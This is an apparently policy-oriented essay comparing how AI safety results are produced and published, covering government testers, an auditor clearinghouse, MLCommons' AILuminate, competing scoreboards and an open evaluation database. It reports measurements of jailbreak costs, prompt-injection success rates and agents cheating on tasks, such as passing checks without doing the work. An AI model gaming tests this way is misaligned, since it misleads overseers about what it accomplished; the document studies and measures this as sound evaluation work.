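Security can justify withholding some results, but the administration has gone further. In August it decided not to release its framework for voluntary testing, according to *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, an opinion piece in Homeland Security News Wire. The article accepts that some details must stay secret, but argues that the public could safely know which models the framework covers and what criteria testers use. Without that information, people may suspect favouritism when a model passes and political hostility when one fails.

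CAISI has also worked through a private company, Scale AI, which in October 2026 published DualChem, the first benchmark from their partnership. Its 600 questions cover chemistry that could be used for useful or harmful purposes. Scale tested about 30 models, which typically answered half the questions correctly, and the best scored around 67%. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous.

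This arrangement lets officials help design a test without running every part of it themselves, and it produced results while CAISI was publishing none. But Scale's main business is supplying training data for AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with developers. Developers could also keep bad results to themselves, because the original agreement let each one choose whether to share its results with the government, as FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reported in 2025.

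The UK AI Security Institute has more money and does publish, but its results are of limited use for comparing products. In 2024 it released results for five models without naming them, as Kaiyom and colleagues complained. Later that year, it and its American counterpart published a joint evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes changes across the models the institute has tested. Officials can use these publications to see how fast a danger is growing, but a buyer choosing between two products needs named models side by side.

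Institutes that test models by agreement with companies have a reason to be discreet, because a company embarrassed by a report may offer less access next time. A law making access compulsory could remove that problem, but it would not remove political pressure. Spreading ownership across many governments may not remove it either. The World Bank, which many governments own, ended its Doing Business rankings in 2021 after data irregularities came to light.

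Staffing is another weakness of government testing. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that nearly 70% of people with new doctorates in AI go straight into the private sector, for pay that universities cannot match. A government tester has to recruit the same people. If it can't, it will either test slowly or rely on help from the companies whose models it scores.

### A clearinghouse with many testers

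Private evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they assess, which can create a conflict of interest, as a California legislator pointed out in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Developers can also limit what evaluators see or stop hiring them. In September 2026 California passed laws that set standards for organisations that employ evaluators and create a registry of them. The laws may keep out incompetent firms, but a registered evaluator could still depend on the developer for its next contract.

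In their memo, Garcia and Siegel Singh call on the federal government to create an Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse, which would oversee auditing firms and accredit those that meet minimum standards. Developers that opted in would pay fees to finance the system. The clearinghouse would assign an accredited firm to each audit, so these developers would no longer choose their own auditors.

The clearinghouse would coordinate testing by many firms, although people sometimes describe such a plan as a single tester for AI. Garcia and Siegel Singh chose this design partly because they believe recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. They want a federal body to oversee the testers even if it can no longer be a neutral expert tester itself.

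Assigning auditors at random would stop developers from choosing lenient ones, but it wouldn't make auditors apply the same standard. Suppose two models each give harmful replies 2% of the time. A strict auditor counts borderline replies as harmful and reports 3%, while a lenient one doesn't count them and reports 1%. If developers choose their auditors, both pick the lenient one and both models look safer than they are. If the clearinghouse assigns auditors at random, neither developer can choose the lenient one, but one model may get 3% and the other 1% although they are equally safe.

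The clearinghouse would also need to prescribe a common method to make the scores comparable. It could, for instance, have every auditor grade the same sample of replies and correct for differences in strictness. More organisations could leak the secret test set if all the auditors shared one, but the results would again be hard to compare if each auditor used its own. The clearinghouse deals well with score shopping but gives up some of the other advantages of a single tester.

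In return, the clearinghouse is less exposed to one organisation's mistakes. If an auditor misreads a whole class of replies, a second auditor's results may reveal the problem. The clearinghouse could also replace a bad auditor without shutting down the system, as long as enough good ones were available.

Part of this design already exists in Singapore, where the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit, coordinates many testers. According to its *AI Tester Accreditation*, the foundation accredits companies that test AI applications, assesses their technical ability, and introduces them to organisations that want accredited testers. Accreditation therefore also helps testers win customers, whereas the American proposal would not let developers choose their testers.

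The opt-in fee is a weak point, because a developer that expected a bad result could stay out. Such developers might join if large customers or insurers insisted on an assigned audit. Political pressure could return, since a federal body that accredits auditors can also withdraw accreditation from one whose findings displease the White House. The proposed audits also need not produce scores that the public can compare.

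### An industry consortium

MLCommons has come closest to running a common safety test with AILuminate, its benchmark for general-purpose chat systems. In *AILUMINATE*, the paper describing the benchmark, Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) argue that a trusted institution can keep a benchmark going for longer than academic researchers could alone. Stanford's HELM project, which stopped adding new evaluations in 2026, is an example of the difficulty academics face in sustaining one.

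A written standard first defines twelve categories of hazard, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, self-harm, hate, breaches of privacy and unqualified specialist advice. For each category, it specifies which replies count as violations, such as one that encourages self-harm or one that gives medical advice without a disclaimer.

Contractors then wrote over 24,000 prompts in each language. MLCommons releases about 12,000 for practice and keeps another 12,000 secret for the official test. The prompts are written as if by people with little or moderate knowledge who either mean harm or are vulnerable, not by experts who study one model and adapt their attacks to it.

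MLCommons sends the secret prompts to a system, records its replies and passes them to a hidden evaluator, a group of AI models that MLCommons has trained on replies labelled by people. Three people rated each of those replies, and the majority decided the label. MLCommons keeps the rule for combining the models' verdicts confidential, because a developer that knew the rule could tune a system to get a perfect score. People check a small share of the verdicts.

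The share of violating replies determines a system's grade. Every grade except Excellent depends on how that share compares with a reference system's. The table shows how the grades would work on 12,000 prompts if the reference system gave 240 violating replies, or 2%.

| Grade | Rule | Violating replies |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% of replies | 12 or fewer |
| Very Good | No more than half the reference's rate | 13 to 120 |
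| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference's rate | 121 to 359 |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference's rate | 360 to 719 |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference's rate | 720 or more |

MLCommons uses the score of the second-safest "accessible" system as its reference, where "accessible" means having fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights. It judges every system against that score, so "Good" means about as safe as that model on this test.

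MLCommons also controls how people use the results. Its *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* state that publishing unofficial results is "strictly prohibited". A company may discuss its practice scores internally, but may publicise only the official grade, with the version and the date it looked up the result. This prevents a developer from running the practice test ten times and advertising the best score. But the wording also covers an outside researcher who runs the practice prompts and finds a fault in the test. The guidelines also forbid comparisons with other benchmarks, so MLCommons doesn't help readers find out whether another test gives similar results.

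To prevent gaming, MLCommons also bars developers from training a system simply to refuse questions on the tested topics, and requires the system they advertise to have the same weights, instructions and safety features as the one it tested. It may permanently ban a system whose developer breaks the rules. It relies partly on developers' declarations to enforce them. MLCommons also offers an online practice test that uses the private evaluator, so developers may be able to learn something about the evaluator's verdicts without seeing how it works.

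### Old results and a shared evaluator

In September 2025 MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* listed English results for 15 systems, all from 2024. It rated four Very Good, eight Good, two Fair, one Poor and none Excellent. It left out GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which were already on sale. In June 2026 MLCommons was still describing version 1.0 of the safety test, and its jailbreak test was still a draft. Models change faster than a consortium can agree on how to update its tests.

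The results also show how much a grade depends on what the developer submits. Mistral Large was graded Fair when tested through its API and Good with an added filter on its output. Both grades may be correct, but a customer who reads the higher one and uses the model without the filter gets a less safe product than the one that earned the grade.

Even a current grade would be weak evidence of how a system holds up against determined attackers. Ghosh and colleagues warn that an expert who adapted the attack to a particular model would get many more unsafe replies. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the testing company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of its attack prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of improvement. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* tells readers not to rely on the benchmark alone. Yet Ghosh and colleagues designed the overall grade to help non-experts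 with yes-or-no questions such as whether to buy a system, and many of them will rely on that grade alone.

The hidden evaluator is the main place where one error could affect everyone. Ghosh and colleagues consider its mistakes the largest source of uncertainty they have observed, and the uncertainty in one result can span several grades. They designed it to miss as few unsafe replies as possible, so it wrongly flags many safe ones. They argue that this bias affects grades substantially less because it also affects the reference system.

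That is only partly reassuring, because a shared error still pulls the grades of good and bad systems towards the middle. Suppose the evaluator catches every violation but also mistakenly flags 1% of safe replies, and the reference's true violation rate is 1%. The reference's measured rate will be about 2%. A system with a true rate of 0.5% should get Very Good, but its measured rate is about 1.5%, three-quarters of the reference's, so it gets Good. A system with a true rate of 3% should get Poor, but it measures about 4% and gets Fair. No system could get Excellent, since even a perfect one would appear to fail on 1% of prompts.

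The 1% figure is only an illustration, and human checks can catch some mistakes. Keeping the evaluator secret makes the test harder to game, but it stops outsiders from inspecting the evaluator for errors. The rule on unofficial results also discourages them from publishing their own checks.

### Members judging their own products

Companies whose models MLCommons grades also help run it. In late 2025 MLCommons' *Leadership* listed ten board members. Eight worked for companies: Google, Meta, Nvidia, Intel, Qualcomm, Alibaba Cloud, Graphcore and Myrtle.ai. One was a Harvard professor, and one was MLCommons' head of speed benchmarks. Google, Meta and Microsoft all have models among the 15 graded systems, and a Microsoft employee was among the board's advisers. Mattson, the consortium's president, works for Google. He also won the 2024 election to chair the AI safety working group, according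 to Kanter (2024), in *Congratulations and Welcome to our new WG Chairs and BoD members*.

Voting rights also favour industry. MLCommons' *Get Involved* lists a joining fee and an annual fee, each $90,000 for companies with at least 500 employees and $18,000 for smaller ones. MLCommons planned to raise its fees from June 2025. Companies of either size get a vote, and academics vote without paying. Non-profits and government bodies pay the same fees as companies of their size but have no vote, so a consumer group with 20 staff could pay $18,000 a year and have no say in who sits on the board.

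There are some safeguards. The working group that develops AILuminate is open to anyone, including non-members, and makes design decisions by consensus. Academics from Stanford and Eindhoven chaired the work alongside Mattson. Rival companies also have a reason to stop each other from bending the rules. A developer may also find it harder to dismiss a test it helped write.

The published grades show no crude favouritism towards board members. Two Claude models from Anthropic, which has no board seat, were graded Very Good, while Google's much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro was graded only Good. But rivals competing for the best grade can still share an interest in a test that makes the industry look safe. Members influence which hazards the test covers, whether it includes long conversations and how strict the reference is. Twelve of the 15 systems earned Good or better on a scale based largely on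 what existing models could do. These grades may fairly describe the market in 2024, but the public can't judge from them whether the market was safe enough.

The choice of systems raises a smaller concern. Ghosh and colleagues say that MLCommons included the four developers of greatest public interest, but also let companies that sponsored the work choose whether to be included. This didn't necessarily change anyone's grade, but it gave sponsors a say in whether the public would see their results.

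### What the White House Accord and Congress would make public

In late September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement with President Trump. According to NPR, they promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. A company could keep these promises without publishing a score or using the same test as its rivals. By November, the administration had not said how it would check that the companies complied.

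Members of Congress have put forward three main proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). A regulator with these powers could obtain results that compilers can't get today. But the power to test or block models wouldn't by itself require the regulator to publish comparable scores. CAISI, also in the Commerce Department, kept testing after it stopped publishing. If Congress wants the public to see the results, writing a duty to publish into the law would be safer than leaving the decision to officials.

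## The case for several competing compilers

After CAISI stopped publishing its comparisons in June 2026, other organisations continued to publish theirs. In July, FAR.AI launched its AI Security Leaderboard and the Future of Life Institute released a new edition of its AI Safety Index. EuroSafeAI's Systemic Risk Index followed in September. In December, Gray Swan, which had mainly tested models for their developers, launched a public Frontier Hazard Tracker. Each organisation chose its own tests and scoring rules, and none needed permission from the White House.

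Some people in AI policy think several competing organisations should keep compiling safety scores. They argue that safety has too many parts for one organisation to master, that nobody yet knows the best way to test most of them, and that readers are more likely to find a mistake when they can compare results. They also point out that a government or a company would find it harder to silence many compilers than one.

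### Why one tester may not be enough

One team rarely has all the skills that safety testing requires. Getting past a model's safeguards takes people who are good at attacking software. Catching an agent that cheats requires building a realistic task with a tempting loophole. Judging whether anyone at a company could stop a dangerous release takes knowledge of corporate governance. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in 2025, its researchers wrote that designing such tests involved so many choices that no single team could explore all the useful ideas.

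Researchers also still disagree about methods. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic published a paper in November 2026 arguing that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves in real use. MLCommons built AILuminate around single prompts. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Andy Zou goes further and argues that fixed benchmarks create a false sense of security because real attackers adapt. Zou's evidence comes from Gray Swan's public attack competitions, which are an alternative to fixed benchmarks. If a single official body had chosen one of these approaches in 2024, the others might not have been tried.

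Even one careful tester can be unsure how to score a model's results. METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks, and the model often cheated. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which put the model's limit at tasks that take a person about 11.3 hours. Counting the same runs as successes raised the estimate more than tenfold, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

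A second compiler helps to expose errors. Suppose each of two compilers puts a pair of models in the wrong order 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree about 18% of pairs, so readers will know which ones to check, and both will be wrong about only 1%. But if half of each compiler's mistakes come from a fault they share, both will be wrong about roughly 5% of pairs, and readers will see no sign of the error because the compilers agree.

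Today's compilers share a good deal. EuroSafeAI runs its tests on software from the UK AI Security Institute, takes its capability figures from Artificial Analysis and uses models from Anthropic and OpenAI as judges. The Future of Life Institute's list of indicators includes benchmarks from Stanford and the Center for AI Safety. CAISI published research with Gray Swan, the UK institute and several developers, using data from one attack competition. Sharing saves money, but it may make the scoreboards less independent than their number suggests.

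When compilers rely on each other, having several of them also gives the public less protection if one shuts down. The Future of Life Institute still lists two HELM benchmarks in its July edition, although HELM is no longer active. If no one updates them, the institute will have to replace them or grade newer models without them.

In the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (18 September 2026), more than 100 people asked every leading developer to host several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and to encourage them to report where they disagree with one another or with the company's own staff. The letter is about evaluators who work inside companies with access close to that of senior employees, so it does not directly endorse competing public scoreboards. But its reasoning applies to scoreboards too, because the public learns more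 from seeing where specialists disagree about a model's risks than from a single agreed score.

Several signatories produce public scores themselves. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, Micah Hill-Smith runs Artificial Analysis, and Stuart Russell and Robert Trager sit on the Future of Life Institute's panel. They all signed in a personal capacity. They know the work well, though some lead organisations that could gain if developers had to host more evaluators.

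### Scores for models under attack

FAR.AI estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to defeat a model's safeguards. It looks for reusable jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that succeed on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity. For its July 2026 results, it tried 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones on each of four leading models, using only publicly documented methods.

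| Model | Reusable jailbreaks from random search | Reusable jailbreaks with expert guidance | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

A cost in dollars is easier for an outsider to understand than a safety score of 0.84, and it reflects how much effort an attacker would need, which is what matters for misuse. The difference between the models is also far too large to be due to chance. FAR.AI used known methods that other developers already defend against, so xAI and Google could presumably fix much of the problem.

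The cost figures for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are lower bounds because FAR.AI's search failed. The real cost could be $15,000 or $15 million. If 0.6% of expert-guided attacks could defeat a model, and the 500 attacks were independent tries, all 500 would still fail one time in 20. FAR.AI also left out more complex and expensive attacks that adapt to a model's replies. It did not assess how useful the resulting answers would be to a criminal, and its cost figures assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools.

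Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is much broader. In December 2026 it listed 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Some of the tests concern chemical and biological weapons, and others concern faults that people might meet in everyday use, such as flattery, political bias and "dark patterns" (ways of manipulating a user). Gray Swan writes the tests itself and keeps the items private.

It also pays members of the public to attack models whose names they don't know. A competition held from 16 to 27 November drew 4,508 people, more than most other compilers could recruit. They sent 5.7 million messages and got a model to break its rules 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.3% against the hardest model to break to 11.4% against the easiest.

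Two of Gray Swan's tests drew most of the press coverage. The first measures how often an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, for example by passing a check without doing the work. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in an average of 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios. According to iAfrica, summarising a TechCrunch report, OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places, while xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

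The second test is for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email or a website. Google's models did best. Attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%. They compromised Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights anyone can download, 94.3% of the time.

Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* reported that Gray Swan sells security services to the developers it scores, and that its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Google's lead in the second test makes simple favouritism towards OpenAI less likely, but doesn't rule out subtler bias in what Gray Swan chooses to test.

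Uneven coverage is a more immediate problem for readers. GPT-6.2 Astra has 16 results on the tracker, while Gemini 4 Neon has eight. Gray Swan has scored 54 models on chemical and biological misuse but only 20 on cheating. Ranking models across the whole tracker would mean comparing some that have results for nearly every test with others that have results for half.

### Scores for companies and their practices

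EuroSafeAI took 1,188 questions and tasks from its 19 benchmarks and had an AI model rework them to test 18 models. The invented workplace settings include background documents and a job for the tested model. Readers can switch between models and companies, change how scores are aggregated, and open each risk category to see which benchmarks the score is based on.

In the worst-case view, Claude Sonnet 5's score drops the least, by 14.8 points, and that of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, drops the most, by 36.6. The ranking changes much less, with no model moving more than two places. The choice of view can still matter when comparing models with similar scores. Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 4 31B both average 72.4, but in the worst-case view Gemma scores 50.3 and Llama 35.8.

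Emmerson and colleagues also asked their 21 volunteers about these controls. Seventeen said they could tell which aggregation was in use. Fifteen said the dashboard encouraged them to try different settings, and the same number said they could find the sources and methods, but only 12 were confident about what missing results meant. The volunteers were people the team could easily reach, and no second group used an ordinary table for comparison. So the survey suggests that people like the controls, but it can't show that the controls lead them to better conclusions.

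The Future of Life Institute grades companies instead of models. Its July 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators, only four of which are sets of benchmark results. Most of the rest concern what a company does, such as whether it protects whistleblowers, who can halt a release and how it handles military work. It uses evidence up to 3 June. The institute wants the results to put companies' reputations at risk, to counter competition that may reward profit over safety.

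Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. A benchmark could not have produced some of the findings, because a model can behave well in every test while its developer gives up plans for dealing with a more dangerous successor. For instance, the reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if danger grew.

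The grades also partly reflect how open a company is. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not return the institute's 34-question survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* and the index itself. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral were also the only companies to fail. They may have weak safety practices, or practices that reviewers could not see. Mistral, which came last, said the framework did not suit its way of developing models. It releases models that others download and run, so it has less control over how people use them, but that does not explain its weak results on safety benchmarks, which the institute also criticised.

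### Google's models on four scoreboards

Google appears on all four scoreboards, and at first glance its results look contradictory.

| Compiler | What the compiler scored | Test | Result | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Cost of finding a reusable jailbreak | About $278 | Second cheapest of four |
| Gray Swan | Gemini 4 Argon | Hidden instructions, within 15 attacks | 2.3% compromised | Best reported |
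| Gray Swan | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Cheating on ordinary tasks | 62.8% of runs | Among the worst |
| Gray Swan | Gemini 4 Neon | Cheating on ordinary tasks | 8.0% of runs | Below the top seven |
| EuroSafeAI | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Harmful behaviour in four risk categories | 73.7 on average, 53.3 in the worst-case view | 10th of 18 |
| Future of Life Institute | Google DeepMind | Company's safety practices | C (2.01, where an A is 4.0) | Third of nine |

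The results in this table could all be right, because each row scores a different model or, in the last row, the company itself. But a headline writer could use them to describe Google's AI as easy to break, excellent under attack, dishonest or average.

Differences between Google's own models explain part of the spread. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon took the same cheating test from the same compiler, and one cheated almost eight times as often as the other. A third, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 18.6% of runs. Since the test was the same, the gap must come from the models or from the settings in which Gray Swan ran them. A buyer who knew only that a model came from Google would know very little about how often it cheats.

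The tests also concern different dangers. FAR.AI tried to make Gemini 3.1 Pro help a user who meant harm. In the prompt-injection test, the user of Gemini 4 Argon is the victim of an attacker who has planted instructions in the user's email. The cheating test has no attacker. A developer could train a model to ignore planted instructions without making it any better at refusing a request for a weapon.

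Even two percentages on the same tracker may not be comparable. Gray Swan reports that attackers got Gemini 4 Neon to help with chemical weapons in 5.7% of cases, which looks worse than Argon's 2.3% for hidden instructions. But the first figure is the chance of a break within one attempt and the second is the chance within 15. If every attempt were independent, Neon's chance of giving way within 15 would be

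1 − (1 − 0.057)^15 ≈ 0.59,

or 59%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a request that fails once is more likely to fail again, so the true figure would probably be lower. By the same formula, Argon's 2.3% corresponds to only about 0.16% for each attack. The two figures look close, but one may describe a risk dozens of times larger than the other.

The apparent improvement across the rows may have come from Google repairing its safeguards between July, when FAR.AI published its results, and November, the date on Gray Swan's reports on Neon and Hydrogen. A change of test between those months could produce the same pattern. To find out, someone would have to run Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Neon through one compiler's test under the same conditions.

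Two of the compilers, EuroSafeAI and the Future of Life Institute, give Google a C, but neither grade does much to confirm the other. EuroSafeAI's grade is based on how two models replied to harmful requests, while the Future of Life Institute's is based mostly on Google's policies and public conduct. The two bodies also use different scales. EuroSafeAI's has 15 grades, running down to F−, and its C for Google stands for 50.9 points out of 100.

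The conclusions a reader can draw therefore depend on the decision they face. A firm that wants an agent to answer customers' emails can take Argon's result on hidden instructions as a good sign, but should look up how often Argon itself cheats rather than rely on the figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash. An official worried about biological weapons has good reason to ask Google what it has changed since Gemini 3.1 Pro. An investor or a legislator may care more about the company's grade. No one can sensibly combine all six rows into a single verdict on Google. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that even the institute's grades do not certify how safely any one model performs.

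### When compilers test the same model

Comparisons are more useful when two compilers have tested the same model. FAR.AI and EuroSafeAI both tested Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In EuroSafeAI's worst-case view, the two models score only six points apart, at 59.3 and 65.4. But FAR.AI estimates that finding a reusable jailbreak costs at least 240 times as much for GPT-5.6 Sol as for Grok 4.5.

EuroSafeAI's reworded requests and workplace scenarios are closer to what a model might get from a careless or mildly ill-intentioned user, while FAR.AI acts as a determined attacker. So the two models may behave rather similarly with most users and very differently with a skilled attacker. A buyer who saw only EuroSafeAI's index would miss that difference. One who saw only FAR.AI's results might wrongly assume that GPT-5.6 Sol was safer in every way. METR found that it cheated more than any other publicly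 available model METR had tested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

Several testers have measured cheating, so it is the best test of whether independent compilers agree. Besides Gray Swan, the Center for AI Safety has a benchmark for it. *CheatBench* (2026) describes this benchmark, which covers ten categories of task, including mathematics, coding and office work. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time on it, compared with 4.1% on Gray Swan's. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that the next most honest model on CheatBench cheated 39% of the time, while Gemini cheated 75% of the time and Grok 78%.

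The two compilers agree that Claude Opus 5.5 cheats relatively little and that some Gemini and Grok models cheat a great deal. Because they wrote their tests separately, their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone. They disagree about OpenAI's models. Four of them did better than Anthropic's on Gray Swan's test, but every one must have scored 39% or more on CheatBench. Timing may be part of the reason, because the Center for AI Safety published its paper in September and Gray Swan's report on GPT-6.2 Astra dates from mid-November.

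The scoring rules differ as well. Gray Swan counts the share of runs in which an agent cheats. In the software category of CheatBench, a task counts against the model if any recorded attempt involved cheating. Suppose a hypothetical agent cheats in 20% of its attempts and tries each task five times. It would score 20% under Gray Swan's rule but about 67% under CheatBench's, because the chance of five honest attempts in a row is 0.8^5, or 33%. Because the rules can produce such different percentages, readers should compare the order of the models first.

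Results from a third tester make the best scores less reassuring. The UK's AISI reported in July that every model it had tested for cheating had tried it. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* adds that the five models took banned shortcuts in cybersecurity tests and afterwards called their own behaviour wrong less than half the time. The tasks were unusual and GPT-6.2 Astra was not among the models tested, so the result doesn't contradict its 0.8% score. But it suggests that a model with a low rate of misbehaviour on ordinary tasks might behave worse on hard ones. The Center for AI Safety similarly warns that a low score on its own benchmark shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities to misbehave that the researchers planted.

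TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan recommends aiming for a cheating rate very close to zero, because agents have many chances to cheat each day. An agent that had 50 chances a day and cheated on 4.1% of them would cheat about twice a day.

### Cost, confusion and uneven quality

Critics of this arrangement object first to the burden of repeated testing, which falls partly on developers. FAR.AI sent its findings to the companies before publication so that they could correct errors, and the Future of Life Institute sent them a long survey. A large company can assign staff to ten such requests, but a small one may have to ignore most of them, which may lower its grade.

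Some of this duplication is worth paying for. Gray Swan and the Center for AI Safety could corroborate each other's results on Gemini and Grok only because both paid to test for cheating. Duplication is harder to justify when compilers test the same subject and neglect others. At least three organisations published measures of cheating in the second half of 2026, amid widely reported incidents of agents breaking rules, yet Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks cover some systemic risks poorly. Competing compilers have a reason to test whatever is in the news, and nobody is responsible for making sure the rest is covered.

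The more serious objection is that conflicting scores confuse the non-experts they are supposed to help. A specialist can explain why xAI does fairly well with EuroSafeAI but fails with the Future of Life Institute. A purchasing manager may decide that safety scores are meaningless, or believe whichever one the salesperson shows them. Developers can also quote the most flattering score, whether or not competition makes compilers more lenient.

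The press can add to the confusion. IT Brew reported CheatBench's 75% figure for "Gemini" without saying which Gemini model, although Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8% or more on Gray Swan's test. A news agency story about the July index, carried by NDTV, put DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth, but the index has Z.ai fifth and DeepSeek eighth. A single official scoreboard would not prevent such mistakes, but it would give journalists only one set of names, scales and dates to learn.

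Supporters reply that compilers can reduce the confusion without merging. They could print the exact model version, the date and the number of attempts beside every score, and link to other compilers' results for the same model. The harder problem is that these practices are voluntary and anyone can publish a table of scores. A weak test may get more attention than a careful one if its result is more striking.

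Quality also varies within the better scoreboards. When EuroSafeAI checked its rewrites, only 67% of the 24 examples about manipulation kept the original harm, the lowest share of any category. So about a third of the sampled items behind that part of the index may have tested something other than the labelled harm. Readers know this because Emmerson and colleagues checked and published the result, though no rule required them to.

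## The case for an open record that anyone can add to

Someone who wants to know how safe a model is may have to look through several scoreboards, a developer's system card and research papers, all laid out differently. Some researchers want to put all these results into one public record that uses a common format and that no institution owns. Developers, compilers, academics and hobbyists could add to it, and anyone could check the entries or combine them in a new way.

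Supporters expect an open record to make mistakes easier to find. "Once you have everything in one place, the discrepancies will come to light," says Leshem Choshen, a leader of one such project, in IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*. If the record held the separate results, readers could also combine them as they saw fit instead of accepting a compiler's average.

Results could also outlast the organisation that produced them. Choshen's database, Every Eval Ever, holds 4,712 results from the Stanford centre behind HELM, and people could still use them if HELM's own leaderboards went offline.

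### What a result has to carry

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes the database and its format, which the team designed with feedback from about 150 people. By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks, originally reported in 31 formats. Each entry describes one test run.

| Part of the entry | Required? | What it records |
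|---|---|---|
| Identifier, format version and date of entry | Yes | Which run this is, and when someone recorded it |
| Source | Yes | Who produced the result, and whether they also developed the model |
| Model | Yes | The model's name and, if known, how the tester reached it |
| Testing software | Yes | The program that ran the test |
| Benchmark | Yes | The name of the test and where its questions came from |
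| Scoring rule | Yes | How to read the score, such as whether lower is better |
| Score | Yes | The result, with a margin of error if there is one |
| Date of the test | No | When the run took place |
| Settings | No | Temperature, maximum length of reply and so on |
| Individual answers | No | Each prompt, reply and mark |

The scoring rule matters because a score of 0.31 may be good on a test for toxic language, where lower is better, but poor on a coding test. The optional parts matter at least as much, since different settings can change a score by many points. Batzner and colleagues made them optional because a stricter format would have excluded most existing results. As a result, 98% of entries don't identify the service on which the model ran.

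Individual answers can reveal errors that a final score hides. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared the answers with the official ones. On one reasoning test, the official replies from Pythia, an older open model, were blank and had scored zero. In the rerun, Pythia gave real replies and scored low but above zero.

### What the survey found missing

In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) present a website they built on this database. (Anka Reuel also led the *BetterBench* assessment.) The site links each result to a description of the benchmark and flags missing information. Its summary view, for officials and other non-specialists, describes these gaps in plain language, for example "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The site doesn't grade models or their developers.

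In June 2026 the record covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results (or 101,955, by another count in the same paper) from 30 organisations. Reuel and colleagues used it to survey how people report their tests.

The first check was whether entries gave the settings needed to repeat a test. For an ordinary test, it required only the temperature and the maximum length of a reply. At least one required setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. For tests of agents, the check also required the evaluation plan and the limits on the run, which no entry gave. On 180 pairings of a model and a benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average.

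Descriptions of the benchmarks were incomplete too. The site has 28 fields for describing each benchmark, such as its purpose and known limitations, and the median benchmark had only 10.7% of them filled in.

Only one party had reported 98.2% of the pairings, so few results had independent confirmation. Reuel and colleagues could compare different organisations' scores on the same measure in 181 cases, and in 51.9% of these the scores differed by more than 5% of the scale. The cases that differed this much make up 7.2% of all the pairings that more than one party had reported, apparently because most of those pairings had no matching measures to compare.

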